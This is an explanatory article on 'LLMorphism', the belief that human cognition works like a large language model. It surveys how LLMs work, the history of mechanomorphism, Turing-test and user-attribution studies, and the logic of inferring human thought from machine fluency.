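# LLMorphism: inferring from fluent machines that people think like language models

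## What is LLMorphism?

LLMorphism is the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model (LLM), the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Valerio Capraro, a behavioural scientist, introduced the term in a theoretical paper in May 2026. Someone who notices that LLMs speak like humans may conclude that people also think the way LLMs do, and may start to regard a friend's opinion, or their own, as text assembled from whatever they have read. Capraro considers this inference an error because two systems can produce very similar language by very different means.

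Public debate about AI and minds has mostly been about people attributing thoughts and feelings to machines that lack them. Capraro worries about the opposite error, that people will attribute too little thought and feeling to one another. Understanding the belief that people think like LLMs requires knowing what LLMs do, and popular descriptions of them are only partly right.

### What a large language model does

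A speech-recognition group at IBM coined the term "language model" some time between 1975 and 1985, and it still has a narrow technical meaning. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Given the phrase "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks one word at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose.

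The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a common program for cutting up text splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Next-token prediction means estimating which token comes next.

A language model is called "large" because of the size of its neural network and the amount of text used to train it. A neural network passes numbers through layers of small connected computing units, and each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin compare the first stage of training, called pretraining, to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950. Shannon had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter and told them the right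 answer whenever they missed. In pretraining, the network guesses billions of tokens, and after each guess the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable.

The standard penalty for a bad guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For the model above, the penalty is −ln(0.44), or about 0.82, if that token is "all", and −ln(0.08), or about 2.53, if it is "that". Training lowers the average penalty.

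A machine can learn a good deal from predicting the next word, because guessing well draws on knowledge. The best continuation of "The square root of 4 is" depends on arithmetic, and knowing that roses, dahlias, and peonies are all flowers helps to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by". Jurafsky and Martin attribute the power of LLMs to the knowledge that networks acquire as a by-product of prediction.

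Developers then train the model further, first on instructions paired with good responses, and next on pairs of responses labeled with the one that people or another LLM preferred. After that, they train it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to improve its reasoning. The finished product may also include a search engine, stored notes about the user and other software.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description of an LLM but not as a complete one. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, yet each step inside GeneGPT was still next-token prediction. The phrase describes a training goal and a form of output, but not what happens inside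 the network between input and output. Anyone who claims that people, like LLMs, merely predict the next word is therefore starting from an incomplete picture of LLMs.

The word "neural" can also mislead here, because the name is not evidence that neural networks work like the brain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these networks as loosely inspired by the neurons of biological brains. Jurafsky and Martin go further and call them neural "only for historical reasons". The idea goes back to a simplified mathematical model of the neuron from 1943, but in their view the networks that now process language no longer draw on that biology.

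### Two meanings of "architecture"

Capraro's main objection to the inference is that similar language does not imply similar cognitive architecture. "Architecture" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

Nearly all current LLMs use a network design, or architecture, called the transformer, which dates from 2017. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents the token's possible meanings. A mechanism called attention then adjusts each vector based on the text before it. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" appeared earlier in the passage, the animal features may drop out. After many rounds of adjustment, a final layer converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

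Psychologists use "cognitive architecture" to mean the processes and representations by which a mind produces behaviour. SOAR, a computer model from the 1980s, is a well-known attempt to describe the human cognitive architecture. It belongs to a tradition that treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols. It stores explicit symbols for things and relationships in long-term or short-term memory and operates on them there. SOAR could run on many different computers, and a computer's wiring diagram would show almost nothing about how SOAR solves a problem.

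Engineers completely know the transformer, the architecture behind LLMs, because they wrote it. But they did not write the procedures that the network learns in training, and a whole research field is trying to find out what those are. Researchers have found intermediate symbolic representations inside LLMs, even though, as Keller and Eisenmann note, nothing in the design or the training explicitly rewards a network for representing symbols. Jurafsky and Martin describe other studies, which found that the networks implicitly represent the grammatical structure of sentences.

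A believer in LLMorphism cannot conclude that people are organised like LLMs just because LLMs talk like people. A critic also cannot settle the matter by pointing out that the brain is not a transformer, because two quite different designs might, in principle, support a similar organisation of thought. Capraro's objection concerns that organisation, and our knowledge of it in LLMs is incomplete.

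### Capraro's claim and its limits

The definition calls the belief "biased", which is a stronger criticism than calling it a heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works often enough to be useful, while a bias is an error that consistently pushes judgements in the same direction. Heuristics produce biases when conditions change. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the example of people judging an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it, which works well in ordinary weather but makes them overestimate distances in fog. Taking fluent, responsive talk as the sign of a mind is a heuristic of this kind, and it worked well while only people talked. If Capraro is right, LLMorphism is a bias because it leads people to see human beings as more like LLMs than they are.

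He accepts some comparisons between the two. People do anticipate upcoming words when they listen or read, and neuroscientists have used next-word prediction to model part of the brain's response to language. But these findings concern one aspect of language processing, and it is a mistake to inflate them into a general account of cognition, so that "people predict words" becomes "thinking is next-token prediction". The well-supported finding that people often have poor insight into the causes of their own judgements can be overextended in the same way. It does not show that every explanation people give of themselves is a plausible story made up afterwards.

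Lin describes much the same mistake in how people talk about LLMs. What Lin calls a "folk theory" is an informal explanation that takes one real feature of LLMs, such as the next-token objective, and treats it as all they are. Experts can hold folk theories too, alongside their technical knowledge. A person who says "we're all just autocomplete" may well be making the mistake twice, first by reducing LLMs to one feature and then by reducing people to LLMs.

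Capraro suggests that conversational LLMs may make some people more likely to believe that humans think like language models, partly through analogy and partly because the vocabulary of LLMs is now familiar. He does not claim that most people, or even most chatbot users, hold this belief, and he leaves open whether a better technical understanding of LLMs would weaken it. The paper is theoretical and contains no survey, experiment or estimate of how common the belief is. Capraro offers its predictions, such as that believers will see human workers as easier to replace, as hypotheses, some of which may turn out to be false. His definition can be useful even if the belief proves rare, but the paper is not evidence that the belief is spreading.

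### Related ideas

Part of the name comes from "anthropomorphism", the attribution of human mental states or capacities to something that is not human. *Social Cognition Unbound*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, gives wrathful gods, fickle computers and selfish genes as examples. A user who thinks a chatbot is hurt by rudeness is anthropomorphising it. LLMorphism does the reverse, attributing a language model's way of thinking to people. One person can do both, believing that the chatbot has feelings and that human conversation is a kind of autocomplete.

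The closer relative is mechanomorphism, which means interpreting living beings, especially humans, as if they worked like machines. René Descartes argued in 1637 that animals are machines without souls, though he exempted human beings. In 1948, when behaviourists wanted a psychology free of talk about inner life, the psychologist R. H. Waters proposed the word "mechanomorphism" for explaining human behaviour with concepts that belong to machines. His subtitle called it "a new term for an old mode of thought". By 1986 the computer had become the obvious machine to compare people with, and Linnda Caporael, writing in *Computers in Human Behavior*, treated anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism as two sides of one relationship, in which people see the computer as a person and the person as a computer.

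The word is also used in the study of animals, where one dispute shows how a reasonable comparison can lead to a bad inference. Karlsson (2012), in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, examines the work of John S. Kennedy, who wanted to remove human terms from the science of animal behaviour. Kennedy compared an animal to a heat-seeking missile. Engineers build the missile for a purpose and it moves accordingly, but it has no purpose of its own. Kennedy argued that evolution has similarly shaped animals to behave as if they had purposes. Karlsson finds this a fair way to teach the difference between why a behaviour evolved and how an individual animal produces it. But Kennedy then moves from saying that animals are like machines in one respect to saying that they are machines, because he treats the missile's lack of conscious intentions as a reason to deny them to animals.

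LLMorphism, as Capraro defines it, involves the same slide, with people in place of the animals and an LLM in place of the missile. Karlsson advises using as many different comparisons as possible, including machine ones, because human comparisons can mislead too and no single picture should take over. This fits Capraro's view that some comparisons are legitimate. It also suggests that LLMorphism might be unhealthy even where the likeness is real, because one comparison crowds out the rest.

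LLMorphism is best understood as a specific form of mechanomorphism, the attribution of machine traits to people. Mechanomorphism includes comparisons of people to clockwork and missiles. LLMorphism attributes a language model's particular way of working to people. Unlike those other machines, a language model produces language, the behaviour people are most inclined to take as a direct sign of thought.

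Computationalism and predictive processing sound similar to LLMorphism but are different from it. Computationalism holds that cognition is some form of computation, but it does not specify which functions the mind computes or what kind of representations it uses. It is compatible with a mind that works like SOAR or one that works like an LLM, so a computationalist can consistently reject LLMorphism. Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself or to guide action. The word "prediction" invites confusion with LLMs, but these theories concern sights, sounds and signals from the body, and a brain that predicts those need not be doing anything like continuing a text.

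LLMorphism also differs morally from dehumanisation and objectification. Dehumanisation means denying a person or group full humanity, and in its mechanistic form people see others as cold and interchangeable, like machines. LLMorphism requires no despised group or ill will, and an enthusiast can believe it of everyone, including themselves. Objectification means treating a person as a thing, such as a tool for one's own ends, which an employer can do without having any opinion about how minds work. LLMorphism is such an opinion, and someone can hold it and still treat people well.

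## Why do people take fluent language as a sign of a mind?

Until a few years ago, only people could answer an unexpected question in good sentences. Parrots repeat phrases and recordings play back speech, but neither can explain what it meant or change the subject when asked. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) thinks it plausible that people use this regularity as a heuristic and infer that whatever produces fluent, responsive language has a mind.

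The value of a cue depends on what else can produce it. Fluent language was good evidence of a human author until LLMs could produce it too. Now it is poor evidence, whether or not LLMs have minds. If they have none, taking fluent language as a sign of a mind is now often a mistake. If they have minds of some kind, fluent language is still a sign of a mind, but not necessarily a human one.

People may also infer more from fluent language than logic allows. The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought. Praise of LLMs tends to turn this into "what is clearly said is clearly thought", according to *AI and its consequences for the written word*. But even if Tegnér was right, clear speech could come from something other than clear thought. A clear speaker may well be a clear thinker, but that conclusion needs other support.

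### Descartes, Turing and Dennett

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes, who thought animals were machines, proposed language as a way to tell a machine from a person. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, and even one that asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out in pain when you touched it in another. But he could not imagine one that arranged its words to answer the sense of whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest people can do. His test was the open-ended use of signs, not the ability to make speech sounds. He observed that magpies and parrots pronounce words without showing that they think what they are saying, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood.

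Descartes thought that only a mind could hold a conversation. He argued that reason is a universal instrument that works in every situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with everything life brings up. That was a fair guess about clockwork, but it fails for LLMs, at least in conversation, because one network answers questions that none of its makers anticipated. Descartes may still have been right that talk normally comes from thought, but his argument no longer gives a reason to believe that nothing else could produce it.

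In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague, with an imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, one human and one machine, and has to say which is which. Turing expected machines to do well in such conversations. He defended the game by arguing that people already judge one another this way. A critic who insists that a machine must have feelings before it can think cannot check for feelings in other people either, and relies on what Turing called the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

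Turing meant his imitation game to test more than fluency. He compared it to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it parrot-fashion. In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the author replies that it would not scan. Answers that hold up under this sort of questioning are stronger evidence of understanding than smooth prose.

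The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory around the habit of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, you work out what its parts will cause. From the design stance, you assume it will do what it is for, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, you treat it as an agent and predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires, which is how most people play against a chess computer. Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, that is enough for the system to have beliefs. John Searle disagreed. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese producing good Chinese answers by following a rulebook, and concluded that producing the right output is not enough for understanding.

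This dispute is still open, and it affects what fluent language could be evidence of. On Dennett's view, language that supports rich and successful predictions goes a long way towards establishing that its source has beliefs, but on Searle's view it could do so only if we also knew something about how the source works.

### People respond to much less than fluent conversation

Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, would have failed Descartes's test within minutes. In its best-known form, it played a psychotherapist. It searched the user's typed sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a question, or used a stock phrase when it found no keyword. Users nonetheless credited it with understanding and empathy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to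 it in private.

The philosophers were defending a demanding cue, and ELIZA's users were responding to an easy one. A few apt-sounding replies were enough.

In 2000 Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed a series of experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. In one, people rated a computer they had just used more kindly when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different computer asked. Yet participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation because these people did not believe that the computer was a person. They described the behaviour as mindless, meaning that words on a screen and a back-and-forth exchange had triggered social habits without much thought. People can act as though something has a mind without believing that it has one, and much of the recent evidence addresses only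 the behaviour or only the belief.

### Turing tests with LLMs

Judges in a Turing test are much harder to fool than ELIZA's users because they know that one party is a machine and are trying to catch it, but LLMs now fool them too. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and a program simultaneously, then pick the human. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments. After five minutes, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

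Both models had instructions to play a particular human character. Without those instructions, the figures fell to 36% and 38%, according to UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. ELIZA, included for comparison, scored 23%, and GPT-4o scored 21%. GPT-4o writes much better than ELIZA, so judges looking for a machine were not rewarding good prose. Bergen attributes the models' successes to their humanlike mistakes.

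Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. Later writers turned this prediction into a pass mark, though Turing had set none. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) contains the objection that a pass by a specially prompted LLM shows only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test that human judges are poor at. Longer tests partly meet this objection. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 15-minute conversations, and a later Finnish test had no time limit.

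Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because LLMs learn from relatively little Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Earlier research had also found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had difficulty passing as majority Finns. The researchers gave the model the participants' description of the game and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it. Thirty-six people each questioned one human and the model in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of these, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

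The researchers scored this with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

A score of 1 means that every judge was right, and 0 means chance. The criterion for a pass was a score not significantly different from 0, which is generous in a small study. With 36 judges and this much variation in their scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and the upper end corresponds to judges being right about two times in three. The 178 judgements made along the way give a more precise estimate, which is also at chance (−0.02).

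Judgements based on language were wrong considerably more often than right. Half of the judges looked first at features such as slang, grammar and typing errors, but judgements made on these grounds scored −0.35, which is worse than guessing. In the exchange that Segersven and Henttonen use as an illustration, the judge's reasons were a missing comma and the word "gonna". Judgements based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14. Those based on known strengths and weaknesses of LLMs scored 0.29, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

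None of this directly shows whether the model has a mind, because the judges' task was to identify the human. Segersven and Henttonen see the test as measuring whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. They add that passing takes more competence than "surface mimicry" suggests, because people ordinarily acquire that competence only by taking part in the community's life.

### What people attribute to chatbots they know are chatbots

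Most users know that they are talking to a machine. Several studies have asked what they think goes on inside it, and the answers depend heavily on the question.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. The median rating was 6. Some 57% chose a number above 1, which the researchers interpret as allowing some possibility of consciousness, but this group's average was only about 37. On the same scale, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory, but only 12 for feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt.

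*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher figures. Its two experiments involved 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes. The researchers told them it was a chatbot and instructed it not to pose as human. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, 90% called it intelligent and 75% called it conscious.

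Participants' countries explain part of the gap between the two studies. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 on average, against 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The wording probably matters too. Colombatto and colleagues asked specifically about conscious experience, while someone who ticks "conscious" on a list of adjectives may mean only that the chatbot seemed attentive. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked an open question about what had made the chatbot feel human or not, fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness. More common answers were the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24%), how fast it replied (23%) and whether it seemed authentic (18%). The researchers suspect that rating scales prompt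 people to endorse traits they would not have thought of themselves. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence that three-quarters of users believe in machine consciousness. The open answers are better evidence for the heuristic, because they show people judging humanlikeness by how the conversation goes.

The second experiment tested whether designers can change these impressions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its reply speed, showed warmth and asked friendly questions. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on the five-point scale, but people rated it no more intelligent, competent or conscious. All four versions ran on the same fluent model, so the experiment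 could measure the effect of adding a friendly manner but not the effect of fluency itself.

People's views can also shift without any change in the chatbot's language. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 participants watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos followed Dennett's three stances. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools with certain uses, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

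| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people. A half-point shift is modest, and the researchers measured it within minutes of a single video. Still, a narrator's introduction changed people's answers about the same technology, so fluency cannot be the only thing behind their judgements. The machine video did not lower attributions below those of people who saw no video, even though cognitive ratings, unlike emotional ones, had plenty of room to fall.

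Attributing a mind to a chatbot does not reliably make people trust it, contrary to a common worry. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and let them change each answer after seeing one attributed to ChatGPT. The attributed answers came from earlier participants and were right about 62% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice, while people who credited it with more feeling took somewhat less. These are correlations, so the ratings need not have caused the behaviour. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran an experiment in which people could entrust points to a chatbot in a game with real stakes, and the most and least humanlike versions received practically the same amount. There were some national differences. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil,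 for example, while one of the more humanlike versions lowered it in Japan. In Chen and colleagues' second study, the videos did not change how often people adopted an LLM's answers to factual questions overall, although those who had seen the machine video were more wary of answers that contradicted themselves.

### The Embodied Hijack hypothesis

Nass and Moon's participants were polite to what they regarded as mere machines. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) offers an evolutionary hypothesis to explain such responses, which persist even in people who are sure that the system has no mind. The article presents no new experiment, and the journal classes it as "Hypothesis and Theory".

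The argument starts from the claim that, throughout human evolution, every source of sustained, responsive communication was a living body that could go hungry, get hurt or die. Even lies, puppet shows and letters came from living people. Macrine combines this with predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by prediction. If conversation always came from living agents, a brain that works this way should very strongly expect that it still does, and so it infers an agent when a chatbot converses. Learning that LLMs have no minds changes what a person says about them, but on Macrine's account it does not affect the process that makes the inference. The person may go on apologising to a coding assistant, or softening a refusal so as not to offend it. Macrine also cites evidence that infants who cannot yet speak treat even objects that don't resemble humans as agents if the objects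 take turns in an exchange.

Macrine overstates the study by Colombatto and colleagues in calling it direct evidence for this split between belief and response. The researchers did not tell participants that ChatGPT lacks a mind, and all participants saw the same ChatGPT label. The study did find a gap between words and behaviour, but in the opposite direction from the one Macrine describes. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said that they trusted it more, yet they took no more of its advice. In the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, users sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot, as Macrine would predict, but they trusted it no more in the points game.

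Macrine proposes a better test. Participants would use two systems built on the same model, one with text only and the other with a synthetic voice and first-person phrasing. The researchers would tell everyone that both are language models without consciousness or understanding, and have them confirm it. During the conversations, the researchers would record how quickly participants excuse each system's errors, how much they disclose to it and whether they follow its advice. Afterwards, participants would state whether each system has a mind. Macrine predicts that participants will behave differently with the two systems but give nearly the same stated judgements about them. Behaviour that followed participants' stated beliefs, or that did not differ between the systems, would count against the hypothesis.

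A positive result would still leave two questions open. The first is what role language plays, because a voice is a powerful cue of its own. An experiment on fluency would use only text and vary only how coherent and responsive the replies are. The second is whether people inherit the expectation of a person behind the words. Anyone who has talked only to people all their life could have learned it instead, and Nass and Moon's explanation by social habit predicts much the same behaviour. Children who grow up with chatbots could help to separate the two accounts. If the response is a learned habit, it should be weaker in them, whereas Macrine does not expect it to fade with exposure.

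Macrine assumes that LLMs lack the kind of agency living things have, but the prediction about behaviour does not depend on this. It is about a gap between what people believe about LLMs and how they respond to them, which could exist whatever LLMs are like. If LLMs did have minds, the automatic response would be accurate, and "hijack" would be the wrong word for it.

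## How is that inference turned round on human beings?

A person who takes a chatbot's fluent language as a sign of a mind is reasoning from people to the machine. Capraro states the reverse inference, from the machine to people, as "if LLMs can speak like humans, perhaps humans think like LLMs". He does not break this inference into premises, and most people who make it probably don't either, so any step-by-step version is a reconstruction of what they would have to assume.

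### The two inferences, step by step

The familiar inference, from fluent language to a mind in the machine, might run like this:

1. People produce fluent, responsive language, and they do it by means of a human mind.
2. This LLM produces fluent, responsive language too.
3. Therefore, this LLM has a human-like mind.

The reversed inference starts from the LLM:

1. LLMs produce fluent, responsive language, and they do it by predicting one token after another from patterns learned in training.
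2. People produce fluent, responsive language too.
3. Therefore, people produce their language by predicting one word after another from patterns they have learned.

Despite its name, the reversed inference is not the logical converse of the familiar one. The converse of "if something speaks fluently, it has a human-like mind" is "if something has a human-like mind, it speaks fluently", which is not about how LLMs work. Someone could reject that converse because a stroke can take away a person's speech and leave the mind largely intact, and still make the reversed inference.

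*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes the fallacy that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking, along with its contrapositive, that whatever is bad at thinking must be bad at language. These two claims are logically equivalent. The reversed inference is not equivalent to either, because it depends on a description of LLMs that the familiar inference from language to thought never uses.

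The conclusion does not follow from the lines above it in either list. Both inferences need the same unstated premise, that fluent language has only one kind of cause. With that premise added, anyone who knows the cause in one case can infer the same cause in the other.

David Hume stated the premise in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, part of a treatise of 1739, where he wrote that "the same effect never arises but from the same cause". A century later John Stuart Mill denied it in *A System of Logic*, pointing out that many causes can produce motion and many can produce death. Mill called it a "tacit supposition" that an effect seen twice must have had the same cause both times. If fluent language can also have many causes, both inferences fail.

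Hume also argued in both directions, from people to animals and back, much as one might now with chatbots. In *Of the reason of animals*, he reasoned that since animals act much as people do, seeking pleasure and avoiding pain, they must think too. A dog that hears anger in its master's voice expects a beating because of what has followed that tone before, not by argument. Hume insisted that one explanation must fit both people and animals wherever they share a mental operation. He concluded that human beliefs about cause and effect must also come from habit, and that reason is "nothing but a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls". This is less hasty than LLMorphism, because Hume had already argued for habit from the human case and used the animals as a check. Someone who reasons only from a chatbot's fluency has no such independent support.

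The inference depends largely on what counts as one *kind* of cause. In a loose sense, people and LLMs are fluent for the same kind of reason, since both learned from large amounts of other people's language. But then the conclusion is only that people learn language from other people, which nobody doubts. The conclusion is surprising only if the premise means that just one sort of inner procedure can produce fluent language, which is much harder to believe.

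The conclusion also depends on how LLMs are described in the premise. If that description includes the learned procedures inside the network as well as next-token prediction, the conclusion is only what we already knew, that people also think using procedures nobody fully understands.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Fluent LLMs create a conflict for anyone who treats the link between language and mind as a strict rule and also thinks of LLMs as mindless. Such a person holds three claims:

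- Fluent language requires a human-like mind.
- LLMs produce fluent language.
- LLMs do not have a human-like mind.

These three claims cannot all be true. This too is a reconstruction, since Capraro does not present them as conflicting, but it helps to separate LLMorphism from other reactions to LLMs. LLMs are plainly fluent, so one of the claims about minds must be rejected.

One way out is to grant LLMs a human-like mind. Whether they lack one is disputed, and many positions fall between a human mind and none. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest attribution of mental states to LLMs, without claiming that their internal workings closely resemble those of human minds. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply to an argument that LLMs do not think, and suggest that if they do, they probably think purely by association. Lin credits current LLMs with substantial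 "functional understanding" in limited areas, but notes that they have no bodies and do not keep learning from experience as people do. The linguist Emily Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, holds that language models understand nothing of what their words mean.

Some of this disagreement is about what "human-like mind" means, and the three claims conflict only if the phrase means the same thing in each. Someone can consistently believe that fluent language requires some understanding and that LLMs have no feelings. Keller and Eisenmann object more generally to treating thought as something a system either has at a human level or lacks altogether.

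Another response is to accept that fluent language has several possible causes, including a human mind and an LLM. This means giving up a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't change anyone's view of people. It is consistent with Bender's position that what LLMs can produce is no reason to think less of people.

The LLMorphic response is to conclude that people have less of a mind than was thought. If LLMs talk fluently without understanding, perhaps people do too. This response also gives up the claim that fluent language requires a human-like mind, at least in the rich sense those words used to have, but it keeps the premise that fluent language has only one cause. Someone who holds that premise and is sure that LLMs talk without a mind has to conclude that people do too, whereas someone who accepts several causes can say that people talk by thinking and LLMs talk in some other way.

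Four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's head, Sam Altman, posted what looks like a very short version of this: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender and her co-authors had coined "stochastic parrot" for systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. In an interview quoted in Language Hat's *Linguist vs. Chatbots*, Bender attributed such remarks to a strong wish to believe that language models are intelligent. Altman may also have been mocking the phrase, since a label that applies to everyone is a weak insult. If so, he was closer to crediting the machine with a mind than to denying that people have one, but the post is too short to show which he meant.

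Bender reports that people now often ask her, "How do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She refuses to talk with anyone who will not take her humanity as given. The question is LLMorphic when the person asking already believes that she is a stochastic parrot. Otherwise, the person is asking for proof that she has a mind, without claiming anything about how people work.

### From language to the whole mind

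Even if the one-cause premise is granted, the reversed inference supports only a conclusion about how people produce language. LLMorphism goes further because it is a belief about cognition in general. Capraro attributes this further step to the way language makes thought publicly visible. People show one another what they think through explanations, arguments, stories and apologies, so a claim about how they produce sentences easily turns into a claim about how they think.

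People may also make a similar inference about themselves. In *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Vincent Conitzer observe that people tend to identify themselves with their inner monologue. An explanation of where words come from can then feel to them like an explanation of who they are.

This step needs the further premise that what shows up in language is all of thought, or at least a fair sample of it. But people use their minds when they park in a tight space or recognise an old friend by her walk, and they need not put anything into words to do so. A sentence also need not resemble whatever led to it. For example, the hunger that leads someone to say "I'm hungry" is not a string of words.

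### Weak and strong conclusions

"People are like language models" can mean anything from an accepted finding about reading to a theory of the entire mind. From weak to strong, someone might conclude that:

1. people predict upcoming words when they listen and read;
2. much of what people say is rote;
3. people produce and understand language in much the same way as LLMs do;
4. all human thought is text-like generation.

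*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) treats word prediction as a core principle of human language processing. But LLMs have become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word, which makes them less useful as models of human prediction. They are more accurate partly because they remember both their training examples and the earlier words of a passage better than people can.

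Bengio and Conitzer argue that far more human speech may run on autopilot than people tend to believe, along with some of the reasoning behind it, though they say they do not know how far down this goes. They accept that a machine can reproduce what people do without doing it in the same way, but they think its success shows that the behaviour needs, in principle, nothing more complex than the machine's techniques. They compare this to Deep Blue, the chess computer, which showed that searching through enough possible moves is sufficient for superb chess, even though strong human players search through far fewer and rely more on intuition. This shows only that people may speak on autopilot, because a simple method can be sufficient without being the one they use. Their better evidence is that, in everyday life, people do catch themselves on autopilot when they talk about something they have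 talked about many times before.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further. "We understand language in much the same way as these large language models," he told a conference in 2024, as Buntz (2024) reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*. His argument rests on more than fluency. He built a tiny language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and he adds that researchers who explained language by symbolic rules could never make their approach work. But the failure of that approach doesn't rule out other explanations, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Hinton also believes that LLMs truly understand language, so he can liken people to them without concluding that people understand any less, whereas the LLMorphic way out of the conflict combines the likeness with a lower view of human minds.

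The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz is near the strong end. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, he argues that the capacity of language and imagery to generate their own continuations is the best available explanation of human language and perception. MPCR Lab's *LLMs and the Brain*, a summary of one of his lectures, extends the comparison to human thought and behaviour in general. Barenholtz also cites evidence from reading behaviour and brain scans, so his case does not rest on fluent output alone either.

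The finding that people predict words does not by itself support any of the stronger conclusions. People can also extend these conclusions to other subjects. Capraro suggests that someone might come to see creativity as mere recombination, or reasoning as a way to produce plausible rather than true statements, and a person could believe either of these without the other.

### Two near-identical essays

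Suppose a teacher sets an essay on the causes of the First World War, and one student's essay is almost the same as one a chatbot wrote. The teacher would be making the familiar inference if they credited the chatbot with a student's grasp of history. To reverse the inference, they would start from the fact that the chatbot built its essay token by token from patterns in its training text, and conclude that the student did the same with patterns from textbooks and lessons.

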